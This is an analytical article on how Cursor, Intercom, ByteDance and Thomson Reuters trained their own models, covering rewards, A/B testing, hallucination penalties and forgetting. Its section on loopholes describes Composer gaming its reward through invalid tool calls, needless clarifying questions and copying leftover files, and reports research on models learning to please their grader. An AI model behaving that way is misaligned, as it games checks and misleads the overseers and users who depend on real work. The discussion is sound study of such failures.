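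Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with controlled live comparisons. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If the reward used the same signals, the first two figures show only that training improved the measures it optimized. Edit retention is also an imperfect measure of code quality, because an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for years.

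Frequent updates are a drawback for customers who need predictable behaviour. A team that tests Composer in the morning may be working with a different model by the afternoon. Cursor's tests catch some declines, but they cannot cover every customer's rules. A company that trains its own model on live use can avoid this problem by releasing new versions less often, or by letting each department stay on a version it has tested.

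### Two loopholes in the reward

Live training produced two clear cases of reward hacking. In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded every example that contained one.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure −1, and a discarded example 0. On a task that the model solves 20% of the time, an attempt with valid calls gets $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while an invalid call gets 0 because the example is discarded. Discarding the example does not directly reward the invalid call, but each failed attempt makes valid calls less likely on such tasks. Since the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1, the other options, including invalid calls, become more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

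In the second case, the model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it lost nothing for code it did not write. Cursor wants the model to ask questions, which is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made a needless question worse than an edit. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team saw this in the company's monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. A test of code quality alone might have missed the problem, because the remaining edits could have been good.

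Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to notice, because real users complain when they don't get what they asked for, whereas a simulation only shows a higher score. They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want. In both cases it did not, and Cursor had to discover this from the model's behaviour. An operator can look for such faults before training by checking what reward the model would get for doing nothing, asking a question or producing an error.

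Artificial tasks also have loopholes. Cursor created 25 times as many of them for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model sometimes recovered the missing information from leftover files instead of working it out. Cursor found these cases with the help of AI agents that monitor the training. The Center for AI Safety describes a similar weakness in benchmarks, where an agent may find the official fix in a project's saved history.

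### Feedback on a single turn

A reward for a whole rollout is also an imprecise way to correct a single mistake. Composer's rollouts can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Suppose the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message, recovers and finishes the task with an above-average score. Training then makes all of the rollout's tokens more likely, including the mistaken call.

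For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a training method that targets individual turns where the model made a mistake. It inserts a short hint into the text before the turn, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The same model then recomputes its token probabilities for the turn with the hint included, and training moves its probabilities without the hint towards these, for that turn only.

For example, the reminder might lower the probability of the missing tool from 0.50 to 0.02 and raise that of a suitable tool from 0.30 to 0.90. Training moves the model's probabilities without the reminder toward these values, so that it behaves more as if it had read the reminder. The loss is again a KL divergence, between the model's predictions with the reminder and those without it.

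This is a form of on-policy distillation. Distillation trains a "student" model to match the token probabilities of a "teacher", usually a larger model. It is "on-policy" when the text comes from the student's own attempts. The student then learns from the situations its own behaviour leads to, which supervised fine-tuning on someone else's recorded attempts cannot guarantee. Cursor doesn't need a larger teacher, because the hint gives the teacher its advantage.

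The method suits failures like Kimi K2's calls to tools it had not been offered, because a hint can teach the model to explain that it has no suitable tool. But it can teach only what the model already does correctly when reminded, and a bad hint would teach a bad habit just as effectively. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool calls. Its announcement does not separate the effect of the hints from that of the additional tasks, so the size of the hints' benefit is unclear.

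### When a model learns to please its grader

Each loophole in Composer's training depended on a particular reward, and Cursor could close them one at a time. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, even when its users want something else. Closing one loophole would not remove this habit, which would carry over to the next reward.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

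*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework that suggests when this is most likely. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Pleasing the grader increases reward in every environment, while an invalid tool call does so only where the reward has that particular gap.

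If the prediction holds, training in one product would tend to produce narrow tricks like Composer's, and the broader mix of tasks that Cursor chose for Grok 4.5 would carry more risk of general reward-seeking. This extrapolates from a theory and one closed model. Companies would then face a tradeoff, because variety is also a common remedy for models that rely on narrow cues. In the tests of agents that ignored a changed task, training on three environments together halved the problem in one of the three.

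## Fin Apex and testing with live customers

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, trained Fin Apex to write the answers for its service agent, Fin. Cursor could check much of Composer's work by running the code, but no program can check whether a reply about a late parcel helped the customer, and customers often leave without saying. Intercom therefore needed another way to judge the model's answers during training.

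Apex 1.0 appeared in March 2026. By then, it was handling nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations in place of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*. Intercom renamed itself Fin in May. Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the company in September, as Dina reports in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (2026).

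### What Intercom discloses

Intercom built Apex 1.0 on an open-weight model but would not tell VentureBeat which one. The company cited competition and its plan to switch base models over time, and said only that the model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Intercom's chief executive argues that pretraining has become a commodity. VentureBeat objects that if base models are interchangeable, naming this one would reveal nothing valuable.

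Fergal Reid, the company's AI chief, gave the fullest account of the training method on the podcast Chain of Thought a month before the launch. He described how the team trains models in general, so some details may not apply to Apex. The team starts with supervised fine-tuning and adds reinforcement learning for harder tasks. Because no customer is present to judge the practice attempts, the team built a separate "resolution model" that estimates whether an answer would have settled the question. The reward combines this estimate with measures of length and the use of bullet points, and open-weight models judge other qualities. Intercom finishes a model, runs it on stored test conversations and only then tries it on real customers, whereas Cursor keeps retraining on live sessions.

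Intercom has not published the number of training examples, the reward weights or the judges' instructions. According to Fin's product page, Intercom trained on past Fin conversations with identifying details removed. It excluded clients with American health-privacy agreements, clients whose data is stored on European or Australian servers, and clients who had opted out. So a hospital or a European retailer can't assume that the training covered conversations like its own.

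Two years earlier, Intercom had decided against training its own models, because each new general model helped more than fine-tuning did. Reid says this changed once general models became good enough at answering from documents. The team then cared more about control, especially over when the agent hands a conversation to a person. It had been adding special cases to the prompt, but a prompt becomes overloaded after about fifty of them, and training can move them into the weights. Fin went from resolving about 30% of conversations to nearly 70%, but Reid credits most of that improvement to the systems around the main model, such as the ones that find and rank the client's documents.

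### Answering, declining and handing over

Fin's clients want answers that come only from their own documents. Suppose a shop's help page allows returns within 30 days and doesn't mention sale items. A general model may have learned that many shops exclude sale items, but it must not tell the customer that this shop does. That would be a hallucination, which is a made-up or unsupported statement. The model should instead ask a question, admit that it doesn't know or pass the customer to a person. It also has to follow the client's policies, even when a more generous answer would please the customer.

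Intercom uses a small separate model alongside Apex to decide, after each message, whether to continue, offer a person or hand over at once. Fin points out that unnecessary handovers burden the client's staff, while missed ones leave customers stuck. Fin reports that the small model handles 90% of cases with over 98% accuracy. A larger language model handles the rest, which are mostly very long conversations.

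A model that is 98% accurate can still miss a large share of necessary handovers. If 50 of 1,000 messages require a person, the model makes 20 mistakes across the 1,000. If all 20 are missed handovers, 40% of the messages that require a person don't reach one. A client would therefore need to know what share of the necessary handovers the model makes.

### The figures from March 2026

Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of conversations without a person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both reached 71.1%. These figures probably come from live conversations, because Intercom wrote in April that Apex had beaten every leading model in production tests over six months. Intercom did not give the number of conversations or a margin of error. Fin's average resolution rate across all clients was 67% at the time, below every score in the comparison,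 which suggests that the test covered an easier mix of conversations than Fin usually handles.

The company also reported 65% fewer hallucinations than Sonnet 4.6, without giving either model's rate. The drop could be from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The figure also overstates Apex's advantage if it comes from the stored tests. Reid says that every hallucination a client reports goes into those tests, and since Fin had been running on Claude Sonnet models, they would contain many of the mistakes those models tend to make.

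When Salesforce (2026) announced the purchase, it cited the VentureBeat article as evidence that Apex outperforms the leading models, so its claim is based on the same Intercom figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger general models since March, including Claude Opus 5.5. Intercom has also released Apex 2.0. According to Fin's product page, it has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first version and 16.5% fewer hallucinations. A resolution is confirmed when the customer says the answer helped. Reid put the number of confirmed resolutions at 30 to 40 for every 100 where the customer just leaves. If that ratio held for Apex 1.0, customers confirmed resolutions in roughly 17% to 21% of all conversations, and an 8.6% increase would add less than 2 percentage points. Apex 2.0 has a stronger base model and new training data, and Intercom doesn't separate their effects. Intercom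 compares only one of its new models, the one for multi-step procedures, with a general model, Claude Sonnet 5.

### How a randomised comparison works

One large gaming client's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% when Intercom switched it to Apex. The rise is unlikely to be chance, because a large client has many conversations. But something else could have changed at the same time. For example, an outage that had produced hundreds of unanswerable complaints could have ended. Intercom also chose to report this client because its rise was the largest the company had seen from a single change, so other clients will probably see smaller gains.

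A randomised comparison, or A/B test, removes most of these problems. Software randomly assigns each new customer to the old or the new model, and both run at the same time, so an outage affects both groups about equally. Assigning customers by type does not have this advantage. In *A/B testing for procedures* (2026), a client asks for random assignment in one of Fin's features because the client could only switch the feature on for chosen groups, such as customers on a certain plan, and those groups already differed.

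The number of conversations each model needs depends on the size of the difference:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two resolution rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good models to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For a rise from 71% to 73%,

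$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.206 + 0.197}{0.0004} \approx 7{,}900$$

The test therefore needs about 8,000 conversations per model, or 16,000 in total. Fin handles more than two million a week and could collect them in under an hour and a half, but the test should run for at least a week because weekend customers may ask different things. A shop with 200 conversations a week would need 80 weeks. With 500 conversations per model, it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

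Reid says the team cares about differences of a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting a rise from 71.0% to 71.1% takes about 3.2 million conversations per model, which would use all of Fin's traffic for more than three weeks. Intercom did run a test on millions of conversations when it moved Fin from GPT to Claude.

Live tests also reveal effects that stored conversations cannot show. Intercom found that slower replies almost always lead to more resolutions, including confirmed ones, perhaps because customers think the agent has worked harder. This makes the result for Apex somewhat more convincing, since Apex was 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model and still achieved more resolutions.

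### When a customer gives up

A large trial measures only the outcome the company chooses to count. Under the rules Sher sets out in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" and "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges the client 99 cents for either. The page states that a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation over. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, Intercom cancels the charge. If the customer instead phones the shop or buys elsewhere, the conversation still counts as resolved.

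A customer who asks for a person still counts as resolved if the client has set Fin to collect details before the handover and the customer doesn't supply them.

In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest (2025), who works for a maker of theme-park photo equipment, describes another case. Staff stepped in when they saw Fin give a stressed customer wrong instructions, but Intercom counted the conversation as resolved by Fin because the customer had not yet asked for a person. During a server outage, the company paid about a dollar for each such reply. Intercom told clients at an event in May 2025 that a staff reply would cancel the charge, then retracted this in the thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025). An Intercom support engineer agreed that stepping in is good judgement and that clients shouldn't pay for it.

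Intercom knows that it could end up with what Reid calls a "deflection machine", an agent that gets rid of customers without helping them. Before it adopts a new model, it therefore checks that confirmed resolutions have not fallen and that their ratio to assumed ones is roughly constant. A worse model could still pass, as in this invented example of 1,000 conversations with each model:

| Outcome | Old model | New model |
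|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms the answer | 190 | 190 |
| Customer leaves, helped | 460 | 440 |
| Customer leaves, having given up | 60 | 100 |
| Customer asks for a person | 290 | 270 |
| Resolution rate | 71% | 73% |
| Customers actually helped | 65% | 63% |

The resolution rate rises by two points while the share of customers helped falls by two points. Confirmed resolutions stay the same, and the ratio of assumed to confirmed resolutions rises only from 2.7 to 2.8. A client could find the problem by reading a random sample of the conversations that ended in silence. By the formula above, about 410 of these conversations from each model would be enough to detect the difference, if readers can tell which customers gave up.

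The billing rules may also affect what a model learns. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, the conversation counts as abandoned and earns Intercom nothing, whereas a guess followed by silence counts as a resolution. Composer learned to ask needless questions because its reward didn't penalize them. A service model rewarded according to Intercom's billing rules would have the opposite incentive, to guess when it should ask. Intercom has not said whether its resolution model learned from assumed resolutions.

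### How ByteDance trained OlaMind

ByteDance has published much more about a comparable system. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes OlaMind, a training method, and OlaBench, a test built from 5,000 of the company's real service conversations. The researchers applied OlaMind to two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and to an unnamed commercial model, labelled "Proprietary Model-B", which produced the best results.

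The training starts from conversations in which highly rated human agents solved the problem. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, infers the reasoning and tactics behind the agents' replies. General models then write new replies using these tactics, and the team keeps the good ones for supervised fine-tuning. A round of reinforcement learning rewards dialogue quality, compliance with policy and correct tool use. The resulting model generates better examples, which the team uses to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the team adds penalties for hallucinations and for replies that are risky for the business, such as promising a customer more than the platform can deliver.

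The table shows the share of replies with each fault, in percent, on the parts of OlaBench that test for it.

| After | Examples | Risky, commercial model | Hallucinated, commercial model | Hallucinated, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 31.1 | 23.7 | 41.4 |
| First fine-tuning | 363,000 | 11.1 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| First RL round | 52,000 | 13.6 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| Second fine-tuning | 250,000 | 16.6 | 38.6 | 43.2 |
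| Second RL round | 52,000 | 8.7 | 19.7 | 25.1 |

The first fine-tuning made the replies more expert in style and much less risky, but it nearly doubled the commercial model's hallucinations. Training on replies written by other models is a more likely cause than training on the human agents' replies, because a version trained only on the agents' replies hallucinated in 28.1% of cases. Hallucinations fell below their original level only when the team penalised them directly. Without that penalty, the final rate was 32.7% in the paper's results table but 27.7% in its text.

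The published reward weights show how such a penalty can teach a model not to answer. Dialogue quality, policy compliance, tool use and a checklist written for the particular case each add up to 1 point, and a hallucination subtracts 3. Suppose a confident reply earns 0.9 on each of the four measures, or 3.6 in total, and an honest "I don't know, let me pass you on" earns 0.5 on each, or 2.0. If the confident reply is correct with probability $p$, and the judges like it equally well when it is wrong, its expected reward is

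$$3.6 - 3(1 - p) = 0.6 + 3p$$

This exceeds 2.0 only when $p$ is above about 0.47, so training favours handing over whenever the model is less likely than that to be right. If the penalty for a hallucination were 1 point instead of 3, the confident reply would always score higher. A company can therefore adjust the penalty to set how sure the model should be before it answers, provided that it can detect hallucinations. ByteDance's detector, also a trained model, matched human labels in 82.6% of 5,000 cases, so a model could learn to make the kinds of error that the detector misses.

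The model learns handover more directly from the checklists. In one example, a customer asks an agent that handles only account recovery whether deleting an account would affect a linked shop. Calling the tool that transfers the customer carries a weight of 5, while answering the question loses 2 points, even if the answer is helpful. Another item penalises replies that contain only a tool call, so the agent scores best by telling the customer about the transfer and making it.

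### OlaMind's test results

The commercial model trained with OlaMind scored 83.64 on OlaBench, compared with 70.84 for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.58 for GPT-5.2. Nearly half of its lead over GPT-5.2 comes from the risk measure, where GPT-5.2 failed in 40.6% of cases. More than 60% of those cases test whether the model admits that the platform is at fault. ByteDance has reason to prevent such admissions, but when the platform really is at fault, preventing them leaves the customer worse off. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 16.5% of cases, less often than OlaMind.

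The live tests are better evidence than OlaBench, partly because OlaMind was trained on much of what OlaBench measures. The training rewards for risk and hallucination use the benchmark's detection methods. Proprietary Model-B judges the benchmark's other qualities and is also the base of the winning model. It doesn't seem to favour its own style much, since it scored the version of itself without the additional training below GPT-5.2 on dialogue quality.

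In those tests, Gao and colleagues randomly assigned users to either OlaMind or the existing service model. They counted a session as resolved only if the user marked it resolved, so sessions that customers left without marking did not count as resolved.

| Service | Sessions | Marked resolved | Passed to a person | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% | 0.004 |
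| Livestreams | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% | 0.006 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The paper does not give the original rates or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The p-values are also puzzling, because if users had marked half of all sessions as resolved with the old model, a relative rise of 29% over 14,100 sessions would give a p-value far below 0.004. Perhaps very few users marked anything, or the team compared daily averages instead of sessions. Readers can conclude that OlaMind did better than the old model, but not by how much.

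Separate results for 14 kinds of community support request are more useful for predicting behaviour. Resolutions rose in all 14, by 3.88% to 69.19%, but handovers to a person also rose slightly in two. After launch, people checking daily samples found risky replies in fewer than 0.05% of cases and hallucinations in fewer than 10%. A hallucination rate close to 10% would still be high for a service that tells people why it has blocked their accounts.

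Intercom's decision to move nearly all its English conversations to Apex is some evidence that the model works, because the company earns money only when Fin achieves an outcome. But Apex also costs about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models, so the switch could be profitable even if Apex resolved slightly fewer conversations. The OlaMind paper is much more useful to another company because it shows which penalty reduced which fault, and both Qwen3 models (76.14 and 78.72) scored higher overall than GPT-5.2 on the benchmark. However, Gao and colleagues do not say which base model served the live customers, and Intercom does not name the base of Apex, so neither source gives live results for an open-weight model that another company could identify and download.

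## Thomson Reuters' legal model and the problem of forgetting

Thomson Reuters has published the name of its base model and scores from before and after training, which Intercom would not do for its own model. The company owns the Reuters news agency and the legal database Westlaw. In August 2026 it put its own model, Thomson, into CoCounsel Legal, its assistant for lawyers. The larger of Thomson's two versions started as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. The launch press release mentioned only "a strong open-source foundation", but the chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Business Insider that it was Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

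The earlier scores matter because training a model on one subject can weaken its other abilities, which researchers call forgetting. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026), who interviewed Hron, reports that Thomson Reuters' first adapted models used simple low-rank adapters (LoRA) and improved at the targeted tasks but got worse at others. Legal work depends on those other abilities too. For example, a lawyer who wants a contract summarised in French, in a table, needs a model that can still write French and follow a format.

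### What a low-rank adapter changes

Most of a language model's weights are arranged in matrices. A matrix $W$ turns one list of numbers, $x$, into another, $Wx$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices:

$$W'x = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Training adjusts $2 \times 16 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ numbers, about 0.8% of the number in $W$. This saves a lot of memory, since training software stores extra values for every weight it adjusts.

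The adapter can still have effects well beyond legal text. The product $BA$ is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that can change every entry of $W$. $A$ reduces each input to 16 numbers, and $B$ turns those into a change in the output. The adapter also changes the output for a recipe or a computer program whose internal representation overlaps with the 16 patterns that $A$ picks out. A low rank limits how many independent kinds of change the adapter can make, but not how large they are or which inputs they affect.

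Thomson Reuters has evidence of this from edits of rank 1. Before the legal training, a laboratory it runs with Imperial College London edited Qwen to give more balanced answers on contested political topics, and named the result Snowdon. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, the model's technical report, give the edit as

$$\Delta W = b\,(v^\top W), \qquad v^\top b = -\lambda$$

Here $v$ is the direction in which the model's internal state differs between sensitive and neutral prompts, and $\lambda$ is the share of that direction to remove. Many choices of $b$ remove the same share, and the standard one is $b = -\lambda v$. The researchers instead chose $b$ so that more of the change fell where it would have little effect on the model's other predictions. For the same rate of unwanted political answers, their edits changed the model's output on a broad set of prompts 51% to 80%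 less than the standard edits did, measured by KL divergence. The two methods also searched for the best edit in different ways, which may explain part of the gap. Both methods train equally few numbers, so how many numbers an edit trains is a poor guide to its side effects.

### Training on 200 billion tokens

To teach the model more law, the team moved to continued pretraining and updated all the model's weights. The team and the data company DatologyAI selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. About a third came from Thomson Reuters' own documents, such as court decisions, regulations, contracts and decades of news. Another third came from rewritten versions of those documents. The rest was general material, including web pages, mathematics, code and text in several languages.

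The general material is included to limit forgetting, a method called replay because the model trains again on the kind of material it has already learned. The quality of that material matters. In trials on small models, replacing a public replay collection with DatologyAI's own selection raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

Extended training on raw court decisions erodes what Qwen learned in its general post-training, because the decisions look nothing like the data used there. Rewriting them as questions, summaries and worked reasoning also addresses this problem by making them more like that data.

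Continued pretraining still damaged the model's general abilities. The team tried three gentler versions, using LoRA, a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) or less text. Experiments on older, smaller models had already found that LoRA tends to learn less and forget less than full training. All three versions also learned less and forgot less, but after the later stages of training, none of these models was better at law or general tasks than a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

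The team got better results by training hard and then partly undoing the change. It averaged the weights from before and after continued pretraining:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1 - m)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + m\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With $m = 0.3$, for example, a weight that training had moved from 0.50 to 0.70 ends up at 0.56. The team compared four learning rates, four amounts of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and values of $m$ from 0.1 to 1. Strong training followed by a merge with a small $m$ beat gentle training on both legal and general tests. Merging takes almost no compute, so an operator who has kept the original weights can test several values of $m$.

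### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

After continued pretraining, Thomson Reuters skipped the separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage that most companies would run next, because it had found that SFT quickly damages general abilities even when the examples cover many subjects. It instead used two rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two of reinforcement learning (RL).

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for why RL does less damage. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for RL, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar levels on the new task only by losing older abilities.

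The explanation concerns how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C:

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After RL | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| After SFT on examples that use B | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 2.00 |

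Both trained models are right 96% of the time. RL rewards whichever correct answers the model already produces, so answer A stays three times as likely as answer B. SFT trains the model to give whichever answer the examples happen to use, which moves it much further from the original model.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many equally accurate ways to answer. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method, compared with 71% in the language models. The researchers then used SFT to train a network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, and it forgot even less than the networks trained with RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did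 as well as RL.

Lai and colleagues proposed a rival explanation at about the same time, that RL preserves old abilities because it also learns from failed attempts. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version of RL that doesn't learn from failed attempts also preserved old abilities.

DPO is harder to fit into this account, because it usually trains on a fixed set of responses instead of the model's latest attempts. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained seven open-weight models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data. DPO caused less forgetting than SFT and could partly reverse the forgetting SFT had caused. Limited drift may still explain this, since the DPO loss compares the model with its starting point throughout training. However, when Thede and colleagues restrained the models' overall change during training, the models forgot less but also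 gained less from the training.

These results suggest that a company should have the model write its own training examples where possible. Thomson Reuters did this for some of its DPO data. Software turned a legal document into a question, and the model began to reason about the question without seeing the document. A second model, which had the document, gave it one hint at a time, such as a correction or a missing point. The resulting answers drew on an expert source but stayed close to how the model already wrote.

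### Testing for losses outside the law

A company can easily miss forgetting if it tests only knowledge and accuracy. In one of Thede and colleagues' experiments, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

*CapTrack*, a paper led by Thomson Reuters researchers, introduces a set of tests of the same name to find such losses. The tests draw on 28 existing benchmarks and sort abilities into what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default (such as how readily it answers and at what length) and how reliably it carries out instructions, for example in tool calls and citations. Each result is a percentage change from the original model. A fall of 5% to 10% counts as moderate, 10% to 20% as major and anything worse as catastrophic.

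The team ran a reduced version of these tests throughout Thomson's training and kept a larger set for the end. These are some of the final scores for the large model at three points:

| Tests | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon (after the political edit) | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Long legal assignments (Harvey) | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Tax, average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
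| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but coding's 9% fall is moderate on *CapTrack*'s scale, and robustness fell slightly more. The robustness score combines two tests. On the first, which measures whether the model detects that a legal question lacks essential facts, Thomson improved from 52.7 to 57.9. The second measures whose instructions the model prioritizes. If the combined score is a plain average, the second test's score fell from about 81 to 63. This drop may be the most important loss in the table for an operator who needs the model to follow the rules of a job.

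Most of the losses appeared before the legal training began. The political edit and a short round of DPO after it took about 210 of the nearly 88,000 processor-hours. Yet three of the four points lost on coding were lost at that stage, and robustness fell by more than a third before later training restored most of it. The team had chosen the edit partly for its low KL divergence, and had checked that accuracy on 18 benchmarks stayed within a point of the original. The fall in robustness and the 14-point drop on long legal assignments did not show up in either measure.

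Chen and colleagues also report that training unexpectedly improved general abilities it did not target. The average across nine groups of general tests rose from 73.5 to 76.7, but more than three quarters of that gain came from the tests on long documents. Without those tests, the average rose by about 0.9 points. Qwen3.5's original score on the long-document tests looks suspiciously low, because the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8 on the same kind of tests and Qwen3.5 itself gained more than 20 points after the brief political edit. A fault in how the team ran the original model, like the ones that affected Kimi K2, would explain the low score.

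In *How we built Thomson*, the company's own account, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) calls the instruction-following score the clearest evidence that the model has not become narrower, citing research that found instruction following to be among the first abilities that fine-tuning erodes. But the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's instruction-following score also held up while its robustness across languages fell, so a good score on instruction following cannot rule out losses elsewhere.

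Specialised training can also remove a behaviour that the task depends on. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, compares several adapted models with their bases. One base, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, made an average of 2.9 searches. The legal model built on it, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, made none, and its citation score fell from 0.194 to 0.005. However, a legal version of GLM 5.3 FlashX searched more often than its base and cited sources better. A test that only required models to answer legal questions from memory would not detect either change.

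### Separating training from retrieval

Thomson's users also have access to Westlaw and other databases, so it is easy to mistake the databases' contribution for an effect of training. Kardos-Nyheim reports that Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality in legal research reports, while leading general models with open web access scored 0.65 and 0.68. The score measures how well the cited sources support a report's claims. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, explain that the test had 53 questions and that only Thomson used the company's databases.

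In the technical report, every model gets the same research tools. The original Qwen scores 0.85 for factuality in legal research, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.86 and Thomson scores 0.83. So the databases probably account for Thomson's lead over the models that searched the web. Training did raise the completeness score for the model's reports, from 0.82 to 0.87 in law and from 0.63 to 0.75 in tax.

A blind comparison by 35 of the company's legal editors has the same limitation. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson to each of five general models in 54% to 64% of cases and preferred the other model in 26% to 33%, but Thomson again had access to the legal databases while the other models had access to the web. When the editors compared Thomson with a version that could search only Reuters news, they preferred the full system in 57% of legal cases and the news-only version in 24%.

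Retrieval does less for knowledge that hardly exists in public. C3 AI, a business software company, has its own system for describing data, which public training text does not cover. Lorica reports C3's results on its internal coding test:

| Method | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 11% |
| Leading general models with agents and tools | about 60%, with responses taking roughly two minutes |

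C3 uses these figures to argue for training its own model, Narwhal. They show that a model may need more than documents to use an unfamiliar system, and that tools can make up much of the difference, but slowly. Lorica gives no score for Narwhal on the same test, so the figures do not show how much training adds. They also come from a test written by C3, which sells Narwhal.

### When the training is worth its cost

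The final training run for the large model took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in computing. The whole effort cost about $40 million over two years, including staff, earlier experiments, legal experts and outside partners. Roughly 30 scientists and engineers did the core work. The company also had resources that few others could buy, including more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, who helped write over 11,000 test items. It can reuse much of this for its next model, so the first one bears an unusually large share of the cost.

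For now, Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, Hron told Lorica. It is mainly used for a feature that puts up to 100 questions to as many as 10,000 documents at once, according to Thomson Reuters. This feature is a sensible place to start because many similar requests give the company many chances to recover the cost of training. Claude, GPT and Gemini models still do much of the other work. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that customers' administrators can switch even the document feature to another model.

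An alternative to training is to spend more on each answer. Chen and colleagues had the original Qwen write three answers and then combine them into a fourth. This method averaged 71.2 across four groups of tests, nearly as high as the 71.9 that Thomson scored with a single answer at about a quarter of the running cost. If a single answer costs one cent, training saves three cents each time, and the company recovers the $450,000 after 15 million answers, or 15 document reviews of the largest size. Recovering $40 million takes about 1.3 billion answers, or more than 1,300 such reviews.

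Hron and Schwarz's launch comparison used this kind of extra computation for Thomson but ran GPT-5.5 without reasoning. Thomson came first on a set of hard legal questions with 35.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. The technical report gives Thomson 31.6% on the same test, apparently based on single answers.

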